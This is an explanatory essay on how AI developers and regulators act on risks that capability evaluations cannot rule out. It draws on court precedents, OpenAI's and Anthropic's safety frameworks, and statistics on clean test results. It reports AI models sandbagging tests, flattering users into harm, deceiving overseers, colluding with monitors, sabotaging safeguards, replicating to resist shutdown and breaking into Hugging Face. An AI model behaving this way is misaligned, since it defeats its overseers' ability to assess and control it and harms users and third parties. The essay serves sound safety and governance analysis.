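# AI risks that evaluations cannot detect or rule out: how developers and regulators decide what to do

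## What it means that a test cannot rule out a risk

Before releasing large AI models, the companies that build them run *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests are often inconclusive. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise scientific papers and answer expert-level questions, and some of what makes it useful to a researcher would also help someone planning a cyberattack or a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, records that in 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out that they would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon, and released them with additional safeguards. Those developers had to decide what to do without having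 shown whether their models were dangerous.

Before testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer has to decide how much help is too much. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and lists nine that use such thresholds. METR itself tests AI models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give.

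*Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine already offers gives none. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so help that rival models also give still counts as uplift. A developer that compared the same model with today's rivals would find less uplift.

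Evaluators cannot directly test whether a chatbot helps untrained people build a pathogen, because the experiment would be dangerous and might breach the Biological Weapons Convention or national security law. Bengio and colleagues explain that evaluators use substitutes instead. They put sets of questions to the model and compare its answers with those of human experts. They also run uplift studies, in which participants attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Some participants use the model, and others use, say, only the internet.

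A test result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and further training. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a test about them, but it still has the knowledge, and a user who later finds a way round the refusals will be able to get it. Testers therefore often work with a version that does not refuse, connect it to a search engine, allow it more computing time per answer, or train it further on the task itself. METR warns that without such work, evaluations may significantly underestimate a model. There is some evidence of this in cybersecurity, where outside teams have reportedly built better supporting software around certain models and got more out of them than the pre-release tests did. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather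 than a ceiling" on what people may eventually do with a model.

### Found, not found, ruled out

A test of this sort can support three different statements, which people easily run together.

One possible result is that evaluators found the danger. In the biological example, novices with the model got much further on the stand-in laboratory tasks than novices without it. A clear success of this kind shows that the ability exists, and later failures do not disprove it.

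A test result can also mean that evaluators searched for a danger for a certain time, with certain tools, and did not find it.

The strongest claim is that evaluators ruled the danger out. This means they conclude, with a stated confidence, that the model has not reached the threshold, and the conclusion has to hold even when other people try harder than the evaluators did or try something else. To conclude this from "not found", evaluators need an extra premise, that this particular search would have found the ability if it had been present. That premise has to come from outside the test result, from knowledge of how thorough the search was and how similar searches have fared on models known to be dangerous.

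In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic its model GPT-4o had become, meaning how readily it flattered and validated its users. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July 2026, cites this case. It adds that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model might do, and concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The *International AI Safety Report*, also by Bengio and colleagues, gives a similar warning about red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for flaws. Red teams frequently miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources are limited, so finding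 no flaws does not imply that the risk is low.

The Singapore verdict is a collective judgement rather than a measurement, but the document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so it is hard to attribute to outside critics of the companies. The verdict is also about tests "in general", which leaves room for exceptions. One is that ruling out a risk is fairly easy when a model is weak enough. If the model fails at elementary steps that any novice would need help with, even after serious elicitation, it is far below the threshold and the missing premise is not hard to supply. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, relies on a version of this argument, which METR quotes. G42 presumes that one of its models is below a threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant public tests than an outside model that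 evaluators have already placed definitively below that threshold.

A developer could once have cleared a model because it failed questions about troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but evaluators lose this argument as models improve. One study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts on such questions. It is still uncertain whether a novice could turn such a model's good advice into a working result, and this is by far the hardest part to test.

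People also make the opposite mistake of reporting "not ruled out" as "found." A developer that cannot rule out an ability has not shown that the model has it. But when a developer can no longer rule out an ability, the reason is often that the model has started to do well on the substitute tests, which is weak evidence that it has the ability.

### Why the question stays open

Sometimes the evaluators ran too few trials. Early uplift studies on biological weapons found little or no effect, and the results were generally not statistically significant. But Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* that the samples were small and the participants possibly unrepresentative. A small study has low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, so it can easily miss a real effect. Recruiting more people is a well-understood remedy,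 though an expensive one.

More people will not help if the test measures the wrong thing. A trial in which a thousand volunteers culture harmless bacteria would measure precisely how much a model helps with that task, but it might not show how much the model helps with dangerous bacteria. Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, since a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut that would be no use in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the general problem that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores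 on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

A test result can overstate or understate a risk. A model's high score on virology questions may overstate the danger, since some experts hold that the need to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures would still stop a novice. Others argue that access to these models already makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Even a well-run test of knowledge cannot settle that dispute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty arises because tests measure what a model can do, whereas risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It adds that developers have little guidance on how to estimate risk from measurements of capability.

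Some harms have no adequate test. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "Research Categories" for emerging risks that it understands poorly or lacks good methods to evaluate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The list includes autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines and keeps itself running, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. Other harms have never happened, so no record of past incidents can suggest what to test for. Ziosi and colleagues list finding a systematic way to identify these harms as one of the field's unsolved problems. Still other harms appear only after a model is built into products that many people use, so the first evidence of them may come from outside the laboratory. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues mention an analysis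 of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it.

One evaluation can have all of these problems at once, but it helps to distinguish them because each needs a different remedy: a larger study, a better-designed one, or evidence other than a test. If a developer says only that it "could not rule out" a capability, outsiders cannot tell which remedy to ask for.

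### Two errors and who pays for them

A developer that decides while the question is open may restrict a safe model or release a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of the safe ones (its *specificity*). Out of 1,000 models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. A developer that followed every test result would release 10 dangerous models and restrict 95 safe ones. If it counted borderline scores as failures, it would release fewer dangerous models but restrict more safe ones, and it would need a better test to reduce both errors.

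Restricting a safe model and releasing a dangerous one harm different people. A developer that restricts a safe model loses time and revenue, and perhaps customers to a less cautious competitor. Its users lose out too, since the model may refuse to answer a vaccine scientist's ordinary questions about viruses. When a developer releases a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on third parties who may never have used it. The *International AI Safety Report* treats this as a standard market failure, in which the cost of making a product leaves out some of the harm it does to society. The developer bears its own losses from restricting a model, but may bear little of the harm from releasing one. Victims can sue under existing law, which should correct some of the imbalance, but harms from AI are difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and it is unclear how well liability will work.

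This is a reason to distrust a developer's own inclination to release, but caution can also harm the public. When a restriction slows medical research, people may go without a treatment, and they are third parties as much as the victims of an attack are.

### Acting early or acting late

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence they may leave society exposed in the meantime. The Singapore Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, adds an apparent reason not to wait, which is that acting only on clear evidence can lead to the systematic neglect of certain risks. Such a policy sounds neutral, but it favours action on fraud, which produces data every day, over action on an engineered pandemic,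 which would produce none until it happened.

Another drawback of waiting is that evidence in this field goes out of date. The early uplift studies dated quickly because the models improved, and developers may have replaced a model by the time a careful study of it is finished. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

Several companies have adopted *if-then commitments* as a partial answer. They promise in advance to put specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a given threshold. This spares them from imposing burdensome measures before there is any sign of danger, but it works only if someone can tell whether the model has reached the threshold. If the test is inconclusive, the developer also needs a rule for what to assume in the meantime. One such rule is *precautionary classification*, which means treating a model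 as if it had reached the threshold because nobody can rule that out. The opposite rule is to treat it as below the threshold until someone shows otherwise.

At present companies mostly choose that rule for themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards, and by August 2026 the company was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Microsoft's policy gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Cohere's gives it to the chief scientist, according to METR. The *International AI Safety Report* found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Legislators have begun to set terms for these decisions. California's Senate Bill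 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices align with both. In each case the developer makes the first judgement, and the authorities receive documents they can use to check it.

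## Deciding whether a risk is hypothetical or serious

When a test cannot rule out a risk, people who want to dismiss the risk often call it theoretical. They may mean that nobody knows how the harm would happen, that it has never happened, or that nobody can measure the risk. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs a different response.

Suppose someone warns that a new model might wreck the economy but cannot describe any steps the model would take to do so. The developer then has no specific capability to test for and no step to block. It can do little of use except ask for the steps and check whether any of them could happen. Until someone supplies them, the risk is *hypothetical*, meaning that only conjecture supports it, and it justifies little beyond further investigation.

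The steps leading to a harm can also be well understood even if the harm has never occurred. A nuclear war between two large arsenals has never happened, but nobody dismisses it as conjecture, because the weapons exist and physicists understand what they would do. The response to such a risk is to examine each step and, if the steps hold up, put safeguards on them. Waiting for a first instance is not a reasonable way to learn about a harm that could kill thousands of people the first time it occurs, though it is for problems like billing errors. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that harms nobody has yet suffered may still need significant safeguards.

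Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is one risk that is hard to measure. It is easy to explain how it would lead to harm, since the developer would wrongly clear a model and release it. But testers struggle to tell sandbagging from ordinary failure. The developer then has to work on better tests and, in the meantime, choose safeguards that would still make sense if the model were more capable than its scores indicate.

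A risk is *serious* if it has a credible causal path and severe consequences, whether or not anyone has observed the harm. It is hypothetical only if it lacks such a path. This definition leaves open how much evidence makes a path credible, which courts have had to decide in disputes about animal feed, petrol and factory air.

### How courts have drawn the line

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew its authorisation of four antibiotics that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. One was Pfizer's virginiamycin. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drug, that the resistance would pass to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working in hospitals. Scientists had evidence for parts of this chain but had not shown how often, if ever, resistance reached patients this way. The EU's scientific committee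 on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern.

Pfizer asked the EU courts to annul the ban and to suspend it in the meantime. A judge refused the suspension in 1999. According to a press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, he found that increased resistance in human medicine could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences. Those two findings were enough to keep the ban in place until the courts decided the case.

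The final judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, came in September 2002 from the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. Under the test quoted in the case note *Precautionary Principle*, the authorities did not need conclusive scientific evidence that the risk was real or of how severe its effects would be. But they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". In a press release, which Times Higher Education (2002) reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, the court explained that there had to be a real risk, meaning some probability of harm. The judgment required the scientific data available at the time to adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they did not fully demonstrate it.

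The court upheld the ban. It let the Council reject its scientific committee's advice only because the Council had given reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court also ruled that authorities may not aim for zero risk, since no product could meet that standard.

An American court had reached a similar position in 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, from an average of 1.7 grams a gallon in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous at high doses, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and no single study established how much harm lead from car exhausts did. Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual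 harm.

The full Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected this by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that a danger is something short of harm, and that its size depends on both probability and severity. A small chance of a great harm can therefore endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. The court would not insist on step-by-step proof of cause and effect where a statute is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontier of science. The agency could rely on suspected relationships, trends and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not on hunches or wild guesses, and it had to explain its reasoning well enough for a court to follow. Congress endorsed the approach in 1977, when it rewrote the relevant parts of the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

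The US Supreme Court required stronger evidence of risk in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the benzene case). Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on it in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The evidence of leukaemia came mostly from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any level of a carcinogen to be safe, so it should set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go.

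The Court struck the new limit down, again by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, held that OSHA must first find that workers face a *significant risk* at the existing level and that a change would reduce it. He wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Stevens said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal. The plurality did not demand scientific certainty, and it allowed the agency to use conservative assumptions that err towards overprotecting workers.

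Justice Marshall, in dissent, thought this would leave the agency helpless against the risks that science understood least, because if nobody could put a number on a risk, the agency would have to either do nothing or pretend to a precision it did not have. Later events give some support to both sides. OSHA carried out a quantitative risk assessment and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 part per million. The agency was able to meet the demand for evidence, but workers had waited years for a limit that turned out to be justified.

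All three courts would reject a risk as hypothetical if it had no known causal path, and none would require that someone be harmed first. They differ on how well the size of the risk must be known. The judges in *Pfizer* and *Ethyl* accepted a risk whose size was largely unknown, provided there was decent evidence for the mechanism, while the benzene plurality wanted at least a rough idea of it. This difference comes partly from the statutes. Congress wrote "endanger" into the statute in *Ethyl*, and the plurality read "significant risk" into the statute in the benzene case, so the benzene case did not overrule *Ethyl*.

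The benzene test is awkward to apply to an individual AI model. Suppose again that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a fair chance of causing a disaster. A regulator writing a rule for all new models could easily show a significant risk, because about 50 in every 1,000 would be dangerous. A regulator restricting one particular model would have to admit that the model was probably safe. It would fail the test if it had to prove that this model is dangerous, because 5% is far below "more likely than not", but it would pass if a 5% chance of being dangerous is itself a significant risk. The plurality did not have to choose between these readings, because OSHA was regulating an exposure that many thousands of workers shared. The problem hardly arises under *Ethyl*, since a 5% chance of a very great harm can itself count as a danger.

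These cases limit what a public authority may impose on others. A company that holds back its own product does not have to satisfy a judge, so it can act on weaker evidence than OSHA could. It could, for instance, treat a model as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe, which is the presumption OSHA relied on when it lost. It is therefore a little surprising when a company's own policy requires stronger evidence than a court would require of a regulator.

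### OpenAI's five criteria

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still current in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) conceded that the company needed an approach extending beyond the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to classify the company's new model, Astra.

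Under the framework, OpenAI makes a capability a *Tracked Category* only if the risk meets all of five criteria:

1. The risk is plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. It is measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. It is severe: a footnote sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
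4. It is net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of 2021 or so.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up AI research, including research on its own successors). OpenAI measures these capabilities for every release the framework covers. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any area, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before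 any formal finding.

The plausibility criterion, like the *Pfizer* court's refusal to act on conjecture, excludes speculative risks. OpenAI also agrees with the courts that a harm can count before it has ever happened, but its definition is narrower than theirs. Leaded petrol, for example, might have failed the "net new" criterion because Americans were already absorbing lead from paint and food. The judges in *Ethyl* let the EPA consider what petrol added to that exposure. Harms that build up slowly and could in principle be remedied fail the fifth criterion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and deals with it through usage policies and misuse investigations.

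A company can reasonably use criteria like these to limit which risks its framework covers. OpenAI's framework is for a small number of catastrophic risks that justify holding back a product, and if every harm qualified, the staff who run it would have less time for each. OpenAI handles lesser harms elsewhere. But a risk that fails the "measurable" criterion can still be catastrophic, and OpenAI has a separate list for some of these risks.

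### Research Categories and the trouble with "measurable"

*Research Categories* are capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria. OpenAI gives two reasons why a capability might end up there. Either it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it does no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against something that does. For all of them the company promises to develop its account of how the harm would happen, to invest in better measurement, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results periodically and considers whether they justify a change in practice. Each category also has a "potential response":

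| Research Category | What it covers | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests from how it performs in real use, so that the tests lose their validity | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability |
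| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging safeguards | Require the case for the safeguards to hold up against whatever OpenAI has discovered, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create a radiological threat, or create or speed up a nuclear one | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

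An obvious objection to the "measurable" criterion is that it demotes risks that tests cannot detect. OpenAI's ability to measure a capability depends on how good its tests are, not on how many people the capability could kill. A risk could meet the other four criteria and still have no threshold, so no test result would oblige the company to hold back a model because of it. The criterion also discourages developers from building good tests, because they don't have to track a risk they can't measure.

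OpenAI would presumably argue that a threshold is useless without a test. If nobody can tell which models have crossed it, the company must either restrict every model or rely on judgement, which does not require a formal category. Research Categories also lead to work and, in some cases, safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version, presents them as a way to keep pace with emerging capabilities. The response to sandbagging is a good one for this kind of risk. If OpenAI suspects that a model is holding back, it can assume that the true ability is higher than the score without knowing exactly how much higher.

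The strength of this defence depends on the category. For nuclear weapons, the label seems to matter little, although demoting them looks scandalous at first because the causal path is well known and the harm could hardly be more severe. OpenAI demoted them partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting, which is a measurement problem. But it also points to barriers that a chatbot does not remove, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and government agencies with the right clearances can run tests that OpenAI cannot.

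OpenAI's response to a model that undermines its safeguards has two weaknesses. The first is that the safeguards would have to withstand only "the discovered capability and/or propensity", so a tendency that testers miss triggers nothing, and testers are most likely to miss it in a model that is good at deceiving its overseers. The second is that the response is listed only as a potential one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, observes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's tables confirm that the firm requirement for such safeguards is attached to the High threshold in cybersecurity, for large-scale use inside the company. The broader requirement, which would also cover any model that is High in biology, appears only as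 a potential response under long-range autonomy.

OpenAI is also inconsistent in how strictly it applies the criterion that a risk be measurable. Nobody can directly measure whether a model helps novices make a pathogen either, so OpenAI relies on substitute tests. A model reaches the company's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That is also hard to measure precisely. So "measurable" must mean something like "measurable well enough", and OpenAI decides what is enough. It would be clearer to use the criterion only to choose the kind of response, with a threshold where tests are good and standing safeguards or a written argument where they are not.

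### Anthropic's graded demand

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) sets a threshold for sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system might, for example, manipulate how its developer trains the next model or tamper with the evidence the developer uses to judge safety. A model reaches the threshold when it is *plausible* that it could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

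At that point the developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not do this. Anthropic adds that while the risk is "merely plausible", the argument can be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of further safeguards and evidence. It might divide up its internal systems and review code so that a model has fewer chances to interfere, or monitor what its models do inside the company. It might also produce evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive, or show by testing that they could not commit sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic links unnoticed damage to irreversible damage, presumably because staff can usually repair damage they find.

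Under OpenAI's criteria, the lack of a good test keeps a capability out of the Tracked Categories, whereas under Anthropic's scheme it makes the risk harder to rule out, so the developer has to supply more evidence of other kinds. At a higher threshold, where AI systems can do most of a company's research, Anthropic also wants analysts to consider that the models themselves may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

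This wording is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them if others do not, because a developer that paused while less careful rivals carried on might leave the world less safe. In its plans for itself, it says it will describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It expects to keep meeting the recommended standard for sabotage but does not guarantee it.

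The scheme is also vague. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ widely over what makes a good risk assessment. The terms "plausible" and "a strong argument" give outsiders little to check, and a developer under commercial pressure could judge its own argument to be stronger than anyone else would. A numerical test score leaves less room for this bias. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. It has begun experimenting with outside reviewers, but its policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of that report omits important information.

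### Autonomous replication under each test

Autonomous replication is a good test case for these standards because people disagree about whether it is serious. OpenAI defines it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to sustain and expand the operation, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition also requires the model to do this without using any capability that OpenAI already tracks, so a model that spreads by hacking into servers counts as a cybersecurity risk instead. The Research Category covers only the remaining cases, such as a model that rents computers with money it has earned or obtained by fraud.

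For the harm to occur, a model would have to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) onto a machine that its developer does not control, find and pay for computing power, keep running when people tried to shut it down, and then do something terrible. The risk is theoretical in the sense that nobody has observed a self-copying model kill thousands of people. There is some evidence about related steps. METR reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which shows that models can act well outside the limits that their developer set. But breaking into a company is different from running independently of one, and the break-in would count as hacking under OpenAI's definition.

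To satisfy *Pfizer*, a European regulator that wanted to act would have to commission a scientific assessment of each step. If experiments had shown that models could perform most of the steps separately, and the remaining doubt was whether the steps would combine outside a laboratory, the evidence would closely resemble that on antibiotics. The regulator would lose if it argued only that a sufficiently clever model would find a way. The evidence seems most likely to fall between these two cases, which would make a modest measure, such as requiring developers to monitor for copying, easier to defend than a ban on a whole class of models.

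*Ethyl* is more favourable to the regulator. The regulator could act on a low-probability risk if the harm would be severe enough, and it could extrapolate from trends in what models can do. It would still need a statute worded like the Clean Air Act and reasoning that a judge could follow.

The risk of models copying themselves would probably fail the benzene test. The regulator would have to show that a significant risk is more likely than not, and nobody has a defensible estimate of whether the chance of disaster is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion. Conservative assumptions could help if there were data to apply them to. OSHA could use leukaemia cases at high exposures to estimate the risk at lower ones, but a regulator of self-copying models has no such cases, which is the situation Justice Marshall warned about.

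OpenAI's criteria also exclude replication for now. The harm is severe by definition, and it might be irremediable because copies scattered across many machines would be hard to find and delete. "Net new" is arguable, because computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but worms do not earn money or change their plans when blocked, as a replicating AI might. OpenAI explains the demotion by saying that its account of how the harm would happen is not yet mature enough. This is closer to a doubt about the causal path than a complaint about tests, though the two are hard to separate because it is difficult to design a test for a chain of events that nobody has worked out in detail. The only potential response OpenAI lists is to promote replication to a Tracked Category, so until then its current category adds research but no safeguard of its own.

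OpenAI has to address much the same risk in its other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, under the name "loss of control", which includes a model evading its developer's control. The framework counts a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than thousands of deaths. The highest of its three tiers includes a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, so they do not yet determine what it would do about such a model. But they do make replication part of the company's pre-release assessment.

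Anthropic has no separate threshold for replication. A model that copied itself out of Anthropic's systems could fall under the sabotage threshold if the company relied on it heavily and it had the necessary access. While this risk was only plausible, a short argument that the model lacked the skills would be enough. The argument would need more detail as the skills improved. A model that a customer deliberately released on rented servers does not fit the threshold well, because nobody would be relying on it for sensitive work.

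A regulator relying on *Ethyl* could probably act against replication while OpenAI, applying its own criteria, would still be studying it. This is because Judge Wright allowed severity to compensate for weak evidence of probability, whereas OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria, however severe it is. A good test of the individual steps would narrow the gap by giving OpenAI something to measure and a regulator evidence to present in court. But it would not measure how often a model able to take those steps would do so, which the benzene plurality would want to know.

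## How much a clean test result proves

Even if a model does nothing harmful during a test, testers can use the result to estimate an upper limit on how often it would. That limit depends mainly on how many times they tried to elicit the harm. The estimate assumes that the testers' requests resemble the ones real users will make, and that the testers recognise a failure when they see it. Both assumptions often fail, but even when they hold, a clean result proves less than people tend to think.

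### The bound from zero failures

Suppose testers send a model 300 requests for dangerous instructions and it refuses every one. Let p be the chance that the model complies with a request of this kind. It refuses a single request with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, it refuses n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be about one in five million. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be 74%. The testers can therefore rule out a compliance rate of 5%, but not one of 0.1%.

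By convention, statisticians dismiss any value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 trials this comes to 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 trials the formula is close to 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. Testers who want 99% confidence instead of 95% should use 4.6/n.

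If people use the model 10 million times, a failure rate of at most 1% allows up to 100,000 failures. Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to lower that bound to one in a million, and the model could still fail ten times in 10 million uses.

The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses will almost always get through 300 trials without a failure, just as a model that never fails would. The same confusion arises in medicine, where regulators want drug companies to apply the rule of three to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug-safety methods, this can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

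The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, at least 95% of such tests would catch a failure. It is also wrong to conclude from this that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. To calculate that chance for a particular model, testers need to say how likely a high failure rate was before they started.

The formula applies only to independent trials. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each one ten times, they have 300 results, but a model that refuses a scenario once may well refuse it every time. If the ten runs of each scenario always agree, the testers effectively have 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

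### What a clean result adds to prior belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Take again the illustrative test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a world where 5% of new models are dangerous. That 5% is the *prior*, the chance that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it. Out of 1,000 new models, the test clears 10 of the 50 dangerous ones and 855 of the 950 safe ones. A model with a clean result therefore has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or 1.2%. As a formula:

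P(dangerous | clean) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.012.

The clean result has cut the chance of danger to about a quarter of what it was. If the sensitivity is only 40%, the test clears 30 dangerous models, and the chance of danger after a clean result is 30 in 885, or 3.4%. The developer sees the same clean result in both cases. At a sensitivity of 10%, the result would carry no information, because the test would clear dangerous and safe models equally often.

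| Prior chance of danger | After a clean result, sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 14.3% |

Specificity matters much less when the result is clean. If it fell from 90% to 70%, the chance that the model is dangerous would rise only from 1.2% to 1.5%. Specificity matters more when the test flags a model. In the original example, the test flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so a flagged model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

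A test's sensitivity also depends on how often a dangerous model fails. If the model fails at a rate p, a test with n trials catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The test with 300 trials has a sensitivity of 95% for models that fail 1% of the time, but only 26% for models that fail 0.1% of the time. A developer that quotes a single figure for sensitivity has assumed something about how often dangerous models fail.

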